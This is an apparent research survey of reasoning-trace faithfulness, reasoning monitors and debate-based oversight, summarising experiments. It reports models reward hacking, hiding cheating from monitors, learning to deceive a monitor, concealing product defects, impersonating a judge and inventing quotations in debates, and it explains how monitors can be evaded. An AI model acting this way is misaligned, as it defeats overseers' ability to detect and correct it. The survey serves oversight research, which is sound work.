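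If all these tests measured the same property, training a model to do better on one should improve its scores on the others. Sun and colleagues tried this with three small models and two sets of multiple-choice questions. They sampled several traces for each question, scored them on one test, and trained the model on the best-scoring traces. In some runs they also trained it to prefer those traces to the worst-scoring ones.

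Training on a test that changes the trace improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases. Training on the unlearning score improved the scores on tests that change the trace in 24 of 30 cases on one set of questions and 23 of 25 on the other. Among the four tests that change the trace, training on one improved another in only 45 of 72 and 51 of 72 cases. Chance alone would raise a score about half the time, so these four tests have only a little in common.

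Many of the gains were also small. On the science questions, training directly on unlearning raised the unlearning score by about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The next best training target, the filler test, raised it by an average of 0.04.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which includes the same study, describes a conflict between two of the tests. When the researchers trained models to respond to inserted mistakes, the paraphrasing score fell in 8 of 12 cases. A model has to change its answer when a mistake is inserted but keep it when the text is only paraphrased. A model that became more sensitive to any change in the text would therefore do better on the mistake test and worse on the paraphrasing test.

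Better scores may not mean the traces give truer reasons. When the researchers read the traces, they found most of the gains shared between tests came from a closer match between the reasoning and the answer. In one example, a model chose "a spa trip" as a way to improve health while arguing that it might not help. After training, its trace supported its choice. A checker would find the second trace more convincing, but a rationalisation can also match its answer perfectly. The researchers say they measured agreement between the tests and did not establish that any of them is valid.

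### Correct answers from unused or invalid traces

Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tracked two scores during such training.

Their score for causal importance is a finer version of cutting the trace short. They stop the trace after every token, measure how likely the model is to give its final answer, and compare that with the probability after the full trace. In symbols, let p_k be the probability after k tokens and p_T the probability after all T. The score is the average, over all k, of

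JS(p_k, p_T),

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are. If the probability is 0.9 from the start, the score is 0. If it is 0.1 for the first half of the trace and 0.9 for the rest, the score is about 0.27 in bits.

The second score, sufficiency, measures whether a reader could get an answer from the trace alone. Yu and colleagues delete the exact answer wherever it appears and give the remaining text to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. The trace passes if the model gives the same answer both times, even a wrong one.

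When Qwen2.5-3B was trained on 40 reasoning tasks, its accuracy generally improved, but the causal importance of its reasoning traces fell on 19 tasks and their sufficiency fell on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, so the model's answer was largely settled before it started to write. Both scores rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Where both ended very low, training the model to answer directly, without a trace, worked about as well or better. The reward improved the answers without doing much to make the model use its traces.

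Yu and colleagues found that it helped either to train the model on a few good traces first or to add the two scores to the reward. The second method matched the accuracy of ordinary training. But a reward for causal importance could also lead a model to state its answer only at the end, whether or not the earlier text contains good reasons.

A trace can also help the model even when its derivation is wrong. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, studied this with artificial word problems. A program can check each step because it has a record of every quantity and the others it depends on. The researchers trained small models only on valid traces, for problems that needed up to 15 operations.

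The share of correct answers that came with an invalid trace rose from 0.5% on problems with 15 operations to 31.6% on harder problems with 23. Just over half of those invalid traces had sound notation and arithmetic, and failed only when the program compared them with the problem. For example, a step might add the number of manatees instead of the number of glands, and the answer would still be correct if both numbers were 21. Luck probably explains other cases, because only 23 answers were possible and always answering zero would be right about 15% of the time.

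In another experiment, the words in the first 30% of the sentences of each training trace were scrambled. The resulting model wrote scrambled openings of its own, and none of its traces passed the check. It still solved 75% of the problems with 15 operations, compared with 25% for a model that had learned to answer without a trace. The experiments show that a trace can be useful to a model without being a valid argument for a reader. They do not show how the models computed their answers, and these models are tiny by current standards.

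### Three routes to the same trace

Three hypothetical systems give the same density argument for the marble and answer C. The first picks the wordiest option, as before. The second answers from a stored fact, that glass is denser than water. The third has to write the densities down and compare them before it can answer. The table shows the expected result of each test.

| Test | Picks the wordiest option | Already knows glass is denser | Has to compare densities in writing |
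|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting the trace short | Still C | Still C | Answer may change |
| Inserting a wrong density | Still C | Still C | Answer changes, unless the system corrects the error |
| Paraphrasing without changing the meaning | Still C | Still C | Still C |
| Unlearning the density of glass | Still C | Answer may change | Test does not apply |
| Handing the trace over | Receiver can reach C | Receiver can reach C | Receiver can reach C |

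Cutting the trace or inserting a mistake into it can identify a system that needs the text to reach its answer. Neither test can distinguish between two systems that reach the answer first, one that then reports its reasons honestly and one that rationalises. Unlearning may distinguish them. Paraphrasing might reveal a system whose answer depends on the exact wording, but none of these three systems is like that. Giving the trace to an expert or a model shows only whether the text is useful, and either reader will judge all three systems alike.

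A planted hint would show whether a system reports following that hint. It would expose the habit of choosing the wordiest option only if researchers already suspected the habit and built a hint around it. Changing the question could also expose the habit, but only if someone thought to try the right change.

Unlearning is the test in the table most likely to distinguish the first two systems, but it requires access to the model's weights, which someone checking a commercial system through its ordinary interface does not have.

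## What does a reasoning monitor learn beyond the output itself?

Many outside checkers can read a model's reasoning trace, but few can make the model forget a fact. Developers automate this reading with a reasoning monitor, a model that reads another model's trace and flags misbehaviour. Developers nearly always have the output too, so a trace is worth monitoring only if it contains information that the output lacks or that a monitor reading the output would probably miss.

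### The most a trace can add

Anwar and colleagues, who rewarded traces for being informative about the output, also worked out when that information helps a monitor. A model reads a prompt X, writes a trace Z and then produces an output O, and the monitor has to detect whether O has some property Y. For example, X could be a programming task, O the program, and Y the property of cheating by storing the answers to tests the model has seen.

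The uplift, δ, compares two ideal monitors. It is the accuracy of the best possible monitor that reads the prompt and the trace, minus the accuracy of the best possible monitor that reads only the prompt. Anwar and colleagues prove that

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X)),

where I(Y; Z | X) is the conditional mutual information, in nats, between the property and the trace once the prompt is known. If the trace provides 0.005 nats, it can raise accuracy by at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. With larger amounts the bound soon stops being useful. A trace that settles an even yes-or-no question provides 0.69 nats, and the bound then allows a gain of 118 points.

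Developers cannot list in advance every kind of misbehaviour they might want to detect, so Anwar and colleagues also consider how much the trace tells about the output as a whole. The two quantities are related by

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X).

Both sides equal the information the trace provides about O and Y together. Y depends only on the prompt and the output, so it adds nothing once O is known, and the total is the left-hand side. Counting Y first and then whatever remains of O gives the right-hand side.

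Neither term on the right can be negative, so if a trace contains no information about the output, it contains none about any property of the output, and the uplift is zero. The uplift can also be zero when the trace does contain information about the output, because all of that information may belong to the last term, which is unrelated to Y.

### A program with two properties

Suppose half the programs a model writes for some task cheat and half are honest. Half use a loop and half use recursion (a function that calls itself), and cheating programs use recursion as often as honest ones. If the programs differ in no other way, each carries two bits of information. The monitor only has to determine whether a program cheats.

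| What the trace reveals | I(O; Z \| X), in bits | I(Y; Z \| X), in bits | Accuracy of a monitor that reads the trace but not the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Loop or recursion | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Cheating or honest | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| The whole program, copied | 2 | 1 | 100% |

A monitor that reads about the recursion learns half of what there is to know about the program, but still has to guess whether the program cheats. This trace is as informative about the output as one that openly discloses cheating.

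The trace that copies the program gets the highest possible score because its monitor has in effect read the program and so catches every cheat. A monitor that already had the program would catch them all without the trace. The same holds for every row in the table and every case the framework covers, since Y depends only on X and O, and so I(Y; Z | X, O) = 0. Uplift measures the gain over reading the prompt, so it can be large even when the gain over reading the output is zero.

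Anwar and colleagues note that a trace can meet their necessary condition, being informative about the output, even if it is only an after-the-fact rationale or contains excerpts of the output. This qualifies an earlier argument by Emmons and colleagues (2025) that traces are easier to monitor on tasks a model cannot do without them. A trace the model needs must be informative about the output, but it may still leave out what the monitor is looking for.

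### Why a real monitor might still want the trace

Unlike the ideal monitor, which reads any output perfectly, a real one may miss a stored test answer in thousands of lines of code but immediately understand a sentence in which the model plans to store it. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out this advantage, which depends on how easily a monitor can extract information. A later study, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), cites three papers from 2025 in which traces substantially improved practical monitoring over reading the prompt or the output alone. A trace also comes before the output, so a monitor may be able to stop an agent before it acts.

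Anwar and colleagues describe two ways real monitors can fall short of the ideal. A monitor can fail to work out what output a trace will lead to (the information gap), or fail to judge whether an output of that kind has the property (elicitation error). If the two add up to ε nats, the monitor's accuracy is within √(2ε) of the ideal.

They expect elicitation error, such as a misleading rationalisation that distracts the monitor, to matter more with current models, which are poor at hiding messages in ordinary text. If a model learned to write in a secret code, the information gap would grow, and the best monitor might be a copy of the same model, which could decode the messages.

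A more serious limit for oversight is that the framework covers only properties that the prompt and output determine. Anwar and colleagues say it is unclear whether it applies to properties of the computation or of the model itself, such as whether the model knows it is in a test. The habit of picking the wordiest option in the marble question is such a property. The answer is C whether the system counted words or compared densities, so someone who has read the answer could still learn something new from an honest trace. The mathematics therefore leaves out the cases in which even a perfect reader of outputs could learn something new from a trace. These cases may also be the hardest to monitor. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone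 wrong.

### Rewarding traces that predict the output

Anwar and colleagues tested the framework by training models on tasks that could be won by cheating:

- In the code task, a program earned the reward by passing two visible tests. A third, hidden test showed whether it solved the problem in general.
- In the mathematics task, any negative number earned the same reward as the correct answer.
- In the third task, the model translated mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The reward depended only on whether the translation compiled, so a meaningless statement such as "True" was enough.

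The experiments were designed to make cheating likely. The code model was first trained on a few examples of cheating, and the mathematics prompt contained hints about negative answers. The models and the monitor each had 7 billion parameters. The monitor read the prompt and the reasoning trace but not the output.

The models here hid their intentions even when training did not penalise them for revealing them, although developers usually expect this only with such a penalty. On mathematics and Lean, the monitor's accuracy dropped sharply when the only reward was for the task. The models wrote what read like real reasoning, with correct intermediate steps, and then gave an output that exploited the loophole. When the researchers added a reward for convincing the monitor that the model was not cheating, the monitor's accuracy fell further on all three tasks. The code model cheated less for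 about 400 steps, then learned to deceive the monitor and went back to cheating.

Their remedy was a third reward, for traces that make the output predictable. The model answers each prompt 16 times, and the reward for a trace z with output o is

ln π(o | x, z) − ln [average of π(o | x, z′) over all 16 traces z′],

divided by the length of the output, where π is the probability the model gives to that output. If an output has probability 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 on average across the group, the reward is ln 4, or about 1.39, before the division. If the output is just as likely after any of the traces, the reward is zero.

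With this reward, the code model stopped cheating during training, and the mathematics model never started. The Lean model still cheated, though much less. The monitor's accuracy stayed high on code and mathematics, close to its accuracy when the researchers directly rewarded correct verdicts from the monitor. That direct reward requires knowing which outputs cheat.

On Lean, traces that were more informative about the translation did not reliably help the monitor judge it. This is a warning, because Lean was the only one of the three tasks without an easy and reliable way to check the output, which is when people most need to rely on traces. While the code model was learning to evade the monitor, the monitor's accuracy and the estimated mutual information fell together, with a rank correlation of 0.93. On Lean, the correlation was -0.1, and -0.42 with the new reward.

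GPT-5.4-mini also rated the final traces from 0 to 4 for legibility (how easily a person could follow them) and coverage (how completely they set out the reasoning behind the answer). Legibility was at least 3.9 throughout, even for the models that deceived the monitor. The table gives the coverage scores.

| Rewards used in training | Code | Mathematics | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
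| Task and convincing the monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, convincing the monitor and predictable output | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

On code and mathematics, coverage rose when the model was rewarded for convincing the monitor, but the monitor was wrong more often. Evidently, a trace can be full and readable because the model has learned to make it look complete.

### A reward that can be earned in code

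The predictability reward uses the model's own probabilities, so the reward does not depend on whether anyone else can understand the trace. Anwar and colleagues examined this with simple equations, such as 32u + 4 = 3044, by rewarding models for reaching the right answer while making the monitor predict a wrong one.

Without the predictability reward, a 3-billion-parameter model did some steps internally instead of writing them in its trace. The monitor rejected nearly every trace, but the model still got almost 60% of the equations right, down from almost 100% when it had no incentive to mislead. With the predictability reward, five runs had three different outcomes. In one run, the model stopped trying to fool the monitor and wrote out nearly every step. In three, it partly fooled the monitor, in some cases by writing mistakes into the trace that it ignored in its answer. In the last,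 it wrote text that the monitor could not interpret. That run had by far the highest estimate of mutual information, and the model failed at the equations.

A 7-billion-parameter model was better at both. Even with the predictability reward, the monitor wrongly rejected 80% of the model's traces. The reward worked well for this model only after the researchers told the monitor to allow for missing steps. They suggest measuring predictability with the monitor's probabilities instead of the model's, which would give no credit for a private code, but have not tried it.

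### Copying the answer into the trace

The models in the main experiments did not earn this reward by copying their outputs into the trace, perhaps because they had not been told how they were scored. As a stress test, the researchers trained the much larger GPT-OSS-120B on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and told it about the scoring. In one prompt they said only that the evaluator rewards reasoning that makes the answer predictable, and in another they described the formula and how to exploit it.

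| What the prompt said about scoring | Traces with at least two copies of the answer | Traces labelled as deliberate gaming | Mutual information estimate | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.051 | 3.94 | 3.81 |
| Predictable answers earn reward | 55.1% | 0.9% | 0.064 | 3.96 | 3.52 |
| The formula and how to exploit it | 26.0% | 1.1% | 0.058 | 3.95 | 3.81 |

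The short hint led to twice as much copying as the detailed instructions. The detailed instructions had little effect without the reward. When the researchers combined them with an ordinary reward for correct answers, only 2.0% of traces repeated the answer. The quality ratings barely changed, even in the condition with the most copying, where coverage fell by 0.29 and legibility stayed the same.

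Anwar and colleagues still consider gaming rare. A model judge found deliberate gaming in at most about 1% of traces, including one where the model wrote that a matching answer would yield "high MI" (mutual information). They consider the differences in mutual information between the three prompts too small to matter. They also looked for evidence that the model was artificially varying its answers to make each one stand out, and found none.

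Their theoretical reason is that the reward compares each trace with others for the same question. If all 16 attempts answer C and all 16 traces state it, C is equally likely after every trace and the reward is ln 1, or zero. Copying the answer into the trace is rewarded only when the attempts' answers differ. If eight attempts answer C and eight answer A, a trace that makes its own answer certain gets a reward of ln 2, about 0.69.

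The argument is sound, but a trace that reasons to C gets the same 0.69 reward as one that only states C, so the reward gives a model little incentive either to copy the answer or to explain it.

The evidence on gaming also has gaps. The judge counted only traces in which the intention was visible, so it could miss a model that repeats its answer three times without explaining why. The short hint raised mutual information by 0.013, about as much as the 0.012 difference between training with this reward and training with the ordinary one. If the reward made a meaningful difference here, the hint may have done so too.

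### When a trace talks the monitor out of the right verdict

Anwar and colleagues' monitor never saw the output, so their experiments cannot show what a monitor learns from the trace beyond the output itself. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) always gave a monitor the final answer and varied only whether it also saw the trace.

They first trained five versions of Llama 3 8B, each to have an unwanted tendency. One complied with harmful requests. The other four learned to recommend the risky or the safe option in a gamble, or the immediate or the delayed reward in a choice between payoffs. They then gave each model a "constitution", a list of principles in its prompt that called for the opposite behaviour. As training went on, the models violated the constitution more often and wrote justifications for doing so. One justification was that a racist essay would benefit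 society because the anger it caused would raise awareness and lead to change.

Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning and distinguish it from unfaithful reasoning. A trace could accurately record how a model rationalized its answer and still mislead the monitor. Outside the harmful-request setting, the prompt may have encouraged motivated reasoning by asking the model for its preferred answer before it worked through the principles. Howe and Carroll reply that the model writes everything in one go and already knows it must appear to comply. When they told the models only to follow the constitution, motivated reasoning usually still increased, though less smoothly.

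The monitor was an untrained copy of Llama 3 8B, which judged whether each answer complied with the constitution. Howe and Carroll counted the answers that it correctly flagged without the trace but approved with it. The number rose over training in all five settings. When they replaced the monitor with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a more capable model, the trace misled it in only 0 to 2 of 60 cases at any stage.

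This count measures only harm and omits violations that the monitor missed in the answer but caught in the trace, so it cannot show whether the small monitor would do better overall without traces. The models also broke the constitution more often as training went on, which gave the monitor more chances to be misled. Some reversals may also have been chance, since a weak monitor can change its verdict when any text is added. A trace of the same length from another case would have been a useful control.

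Still, the experiment shows that a monitor can have everything it needs in the output and switch from the right verdict to a wrong one after reading an explanation. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) likewise found that altered traces can mislead model judges, and treats this as a reason to check claims in a trace against observable evidence. A stronger monitor helps, but Howe and Carroll point out that developers tend to use small ones to save time and money.

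### A penalty that landed on the reasoning

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) argues for leaving written reasoning alone, citing a case in which training accidentally penalised a model for what it wrote in its trace. The penalty was meant for shortcuts, ways of earning the reward without doing the task properly. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

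The two figures measure different things. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), where the 61% is a relative fall in how often words associated with hacking appeared. Over the same period, solution features associated with such hacking became 26% more common. If the number of hacks rose at the same rate, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end, and the number of silent hacks, which the model did not mention, rose from about 11 to about 46. The number it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A monitor that searched for hacking terms would therefore have reported a large improvement while silent hacks roughly quadrupled.

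Google analysed one small run that was not part of any production model. In a comparable run without the penalty, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning it. But Anwar and colleagues' models learned to hide their cheating on mathematics and Lean without any pressure on their traces. Developers who put no pressure on the reasoning remove one cause of concealment, but may still need to check that the trace matches what the model does.

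### Training a model to be easier to monitor

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues used the predictability reward to repair models that already hid things. This stage of training used no task reward, misbehaviour labels or monitor. They changed the method to concentrate the reward on the least informative traces, so that a model could not raise its average by improving traces that were already good. They also added a penalty for changing which output follows a given trace, which makes it harder for the model to give words a private meaning.

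The researchers began with a code model that cheated on most problems and hid the cheating from a monitor that read only the trace. For comparison, they trained some copies of the model to write longer traces and trained others without the penalty.

| Code model | Programs that cheated | Cheating programs caught | Other programs wrongly flagged | Programs that passed every test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
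| Before the repair | 86.3% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 11.2% |
| After the repair | 26.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% | 48.6% |
| Trained to write longer traces | 64.4% | 3.9% | 3.0% | 26.5% |
| Repaired without the penalty | 10.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% | 20.7% |

After the repair, the number of undetected cheats per 100 programs fell from about 85 to 17, mostly because the model cheated less. If the monitor had still caught only 1.4% of cheats, 26 would have gone undetected. Anwar and colleagues call this effect "replacement", where the model reasons and behaves differently, and distinguish it from "revelation", where the model behaves as before but the cheating shows in its reasoning. Replacement is welcome, but it provides little evidence about whether a monitor can rely on the remaining traces. Even after the repair, the monitor missed more than 60% of the cheating.

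The trace revealed more in a second experiment. GPT-OSS-120B had learned from invented documents to conceal product defects from customers and to avoid mentioning the concealment in its trace. When a product had a defect, the model denied it 55.6% of the time, and the monitor caught 39.5% of those denials. After the repair, the model denied 24.5% of defects, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the denials. Missed denials fell from about 34 to fewer than 2 in every 100 cases with a defect.

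The training also helped with models that had not learned to hide anything. Monitors read part of a trace written in response to a harmful request and predicted whether the final response would be safe. On one benchmark, HarmBench, the training raised a monitor's accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe responses, from 63.8% to 74.6%. Longer traces cannot explain the gain, because the traces were 11% shorter and rewarding length instead lowered accuracy to 58.6%.

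To find out whether copied answers explained why the traces were easy to monitor, the researchers deleted every copy they detected and repeated the tests. The traces remained almost as easy to monitor. This is better evidence than the low rate of deliberate gaming because it tests what a monitor can learn without the detected copies. But the test depends on finding every copy, and a paraphrase of the answer may survive.

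The traces also matched behaviour more closely. Before the repair, the code model often described a general solution and then wrote a program that stored the test answers. Afterwards, it more often described what the program did. On the requests for harmful content, traces influenced the response no more than before, but fewer of them contained a plan to comply that the model then dropped.

None of these experiments compared a monitor that has only the output with one that also has the trace. In the code task, the researchers identified the programs that cheated by running a hidden test on them. The results show that training can bring traces and outputs back into agreement, which is most useful when a monitor has to act before the output exists or cannot check the output. Researchers do not yet know how long the improvement lasts under further training, or against a model that is trying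 to evade a monitor.

### When the checker sees only a summary

Several AI companies show users a summary of the trace instead of the trace. We have little direct evidence of how this affects a person's or a monitor's ability to catch errors, but the framework gives some idea of what to expect.

If the summariser reads only the prompt and the trace, the summary cannot contain more information about the output than the trace did. It may be easier to follow but omit the part that matters. In the two-property example, a trace could mention both the recursion and the stored test answers, and a summariser could reasonably keep only the recursion as the main idea. The summary would then retain one of the two bits and contain no information about cheating.

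A summariser that also reads the output could find stored answers in the program and mention them even if the trace did not. The monitor would catch more cheating, but this information would come from the summariser's reading of the program, and the monitor might conclude that the model had been open about its plan. The summariser might also hide a mismatch between the trace and the output, which is often the best sign that something is wrong.

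The nearest experimental evidence comes from Anwar and colleagues, who trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly. On a set of GPQA questions, the average trace shrank from 71 sentences to 24, while GPT-5.6-Luna's combined rating for coverage and legibility fell only from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Training with the predictability reward then recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length, although simply rewarding longer traces did about as well here.

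Dropping two thirds of the sentences therefore did little harm by this measure. But unlike a summary, which is new text that the model never used, a shortened trace is still the text the model reasons in. The rating also reflects how complete and clear a trace looked to another model, not how many errors a monitor would have missed without the deleted sentences.

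## Do debate judges respond to the arguments?

A reasoning monitor reads one model's account with no rebuttal. In debate, an oversight method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two copies of a model defend different answers to a question and respond to each other. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. The method depends on false claims being harder to defend than to refute. If they are, a model trained to win debates should learn to argue for true answers.

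Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy as a comparison for debate in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for an answer chosen by coin flip, and the judge can ask questions. They meant it as a worst case of ordinary training on human ratings, where a model may learn to sound right to people who can't check its claims.

### What the names give away

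Suppose A and B are equally likely to be the right answer. Both appear in every debate transcript, so seeing them doesn't help the judge choose. To do better than 50%, the judge has to use something else in the speeches or prior knowledge.

A consultant names only one answer, and what this reveals depends on who chose it. In open consultancy, the model defends the answer it prefers. If that answer is right 80% of the time, its name alone carries

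1 − h(0.8) ≈ 0.28 bits

about the truth, where h is the entropy of a yes-or-no variable. A judge who copies it is right 80% of the time. When a coin flip decides, the name carries no information about the truth, and copying it scores 50%. But the name still tells an agreeable judge which way to lean.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that judges do worse under consultancy than under debate when the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. Part of that gap may come from a tendency to agree with whoever is speaking, which causes fewer errors when two speakers disagree.

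In a debate over the marble question, the marble's defender can quote a table that gives glass a density of 2.5, while the cork's defender has no figure that helps. One judge follows the reasoning, compares 2.5 with 1.0 for water, and picks the marble. Another picks the marble without following the reasoning, because only its defender quoted a table.

Besides the presence of a quotation, several other things can sway a judge or point to the right side:

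- A false answer may be harder to defend fluently and confidently. When GPT-4 was the consultant, Michael and colleagues' judges were right 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong answer and 74% if it argued for the right one, perhaps because clumsy lies were easy to spot.
- Dishonest debaters often took longer to write their speeches. Michael and colleagues hid each speech until both were ready, so that judges couldn't use the delay as a clue.
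- A judge may favour whoever speaks first, which helps only if the side with the right answer tends to speak first.
- The judge may already have a good guess. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that people who saw only a question and two possible answers were right 60% of the time.

### The same case with and without replies

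Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) made an early attempt to separate these influences in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to argue about short stories that the judge could not read. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on earlier human verdicts, saw only the speeches and the passages they quoted. Without training on those verdicts, GPT-4-Turbo had agreed with the consultant 72% of the time.

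| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, for either answer | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and then pooled | 72% |
| Both consultants' speeches together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Pooling can correct a judge who sides with every consultant. Suppose A is the right answer. The judge gives A a probability of 0.8 after hearing the consultant for A, and 0.3 after separately hearing the consultant for B. The second verdict is wrong, but the average probability for A is 0.55, so the pooled verdict is right.

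Most of the improvement over a single consultant came before anyone could reply. The chance to reply added at most 2 points, and even that gain may come from training, since only the debaters had trained against an opponent. The judge was also just as accurate on debates with a single round of speeches, where neither debater could reply.

In the longer debates, the debaters did appear to rebut each other. In one, they disagreed about whether a family was travelling to colonise planets or to make money, and each accused the other of misreading a quotation. Arnesen and colleagues could not tell whether such replies were too weak to help or whether the judge ignored them.

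An opponent may still be useful during training. By the end of training, the debaters were quoting 96% more words from the stories than at the start, and the judge's accuracy had risen by 4 points. Training the consultants brought no such gain. Debaters that persuaded the trained judge also tended to persuade an untrained GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98), but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. The consultants seem to have partly learned what worked on one particular judge.

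### A critic who chooses a side

In that study the judge did not have the story, so a speech could help just by revealing a passage. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) let the judge see the whole problem. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. A proposer wrote a solution, and a critic, another copy of the same model, decided whether it was right and gave reasons. After both gave further speeches, a weaker model judged the solution. The paper compared debate with open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

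The table gives the gain in macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. It also shows how often the verdict stayed the same when the judge read only the solution and the critic's opening.

| Debaters and judge | Gain over consultancy, in points | Same verdict from openings alone | Judge's errors in full debates | Critic's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
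| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | 14.0 | 99.2% | 8% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, puzzles | 15.7 | 94.1% | 19% | 22% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B, programs | 14.0 | 96.3% | 12% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, programs | 1.4 | 93.6% | 17% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, programs | -0.2 | 86.6% | 22% | 24% |

Debate helped on the first three pairings and made no detectable difference on the last two. The size of the gain depended on the judge. For the larger Qwen pair, the gain shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt and to 3.3 points when the judge was as large as the debaters.

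The critic mainly helped judges reject wrong solutions. In the three pairings that improved, judges endorsed a wrong solution on a smaller share of all problems than under consultancy, by 7 to 10 percentage points. One program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. It accepted any total of at least n, although the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without the critic, the judge reran the sample cases and approved the program. After the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge made up a new test and found the bug.

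One-sided text had a different effect on the puzzles, where reading the proposer's defence as well as its solution made both right and wrong solutions more convincing to the judges. The Opus judge rejected a right solution on 2.5% of puzzles, down from 21.0%, but endorsed a wrong one on 27.7%, up from 16.0%. For the Gemini judge, wrong rejections fell from 10.8% to 0.8%, and wrong endorsements rose from 13.3% to 18.3%. Total errors fell for both judges.

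In the three pairings that gained, the judge reached the same verdict from the openings alone as from the full debate 94% to 99% of the time, so the rebuttals added almost nothing. The weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, did respond to the rebuttals, changing 104 rejections to endorsements and only 28 endorsements to rejections, but its verdicts became no more accurate.

But this agreement does not show that the critic's reasons mattered. The critic was free to choose its side, so its verdict is informative in the same way as an open consultant's answer. A judge who copied the verdict and ignored the reasons would make exactly the critic's errors, and the error rates in the table are close. None of Elasky and colleagues' five formats had the critic say only "agree" or "disagree", which would be the counterpart of the bare endorsement "I am confident this is right".

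There is other evidence that judges checked the critic's claims. A version of Claude Opus read a sample of verdicts and recorded whether the judge had done any work of its own. On the pairings that gained, it found such work in at least 91% of correct verdicts when a critic was present. For gpt-oss-20B, the share fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. In one case, the critic correctly said that a program failed when n was 0, but the judge rejected the criticism, citing a special case for 0 that the program did not contain.

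No person has checked these labels. They are also based on the judge's written justification for its verdict, which may be an after-the-fact rationale. The difference between judges is large enough to take seriously, but it would be more convincing alongside a test of the verdict alone.

When a protocol ends with the advisers agreeing, the judge can again adopt their answer without evaluating their reasons. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two advisers resolve their differences step by step instead of debating. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's performance by 6.3% but lowered that of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. The paper suggests that weak judges find a consensus easier to verify. They may also do better simply by adopting it.

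### Debaters that train against the judge

The results on rebuttals come from judges reading finished debates or from fairly light training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as judge. When the solver trained alone, it learned to write comments that impersonated the judge, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. When it trained with a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic.

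In preliminary runs, letting the solver rebut the critic brought no further benefit. But when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, the rebuttal made the judge's verdicts more reliable, and the solver was nearly as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge and no rebuttal.

With the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution, falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and used bold type and capitals for emphasis. The solver's rebuttals used similar tactics, but the judge seemed to pay more attention to the mathematics after reading them. Rebuttal can therefore improve verdicts even when much of it is bluster, though it is unclear how.

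The judge was also vulnerable to length. Without a word limit, the critic wrote more and more and soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which may also have prevented some good explanations. The solver learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge had to choose between two solutions side by side than when it read one at a time.

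### Reading-comprehension debates with human judges

The early results with people conflict. In two studies from 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that one-turn and two-turn debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. A year later, Michael and colleagues found that debates did help. Their judges, who could not read the text, were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% after consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the figures were 78% and 80%, with no detectable difference. Khan and colleagues found a benefit with GPT-4-Turbo as the debater. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies, while model judges were right 76% of the time after debates and 54% after consultancies.

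Michael and colleagues attributed their success to longer, more flexible debates in which the judge could take part. Khan and colleagues' judges did as well when they only read a finished transcript as when they took part, which is evidence against participation as the explanation.

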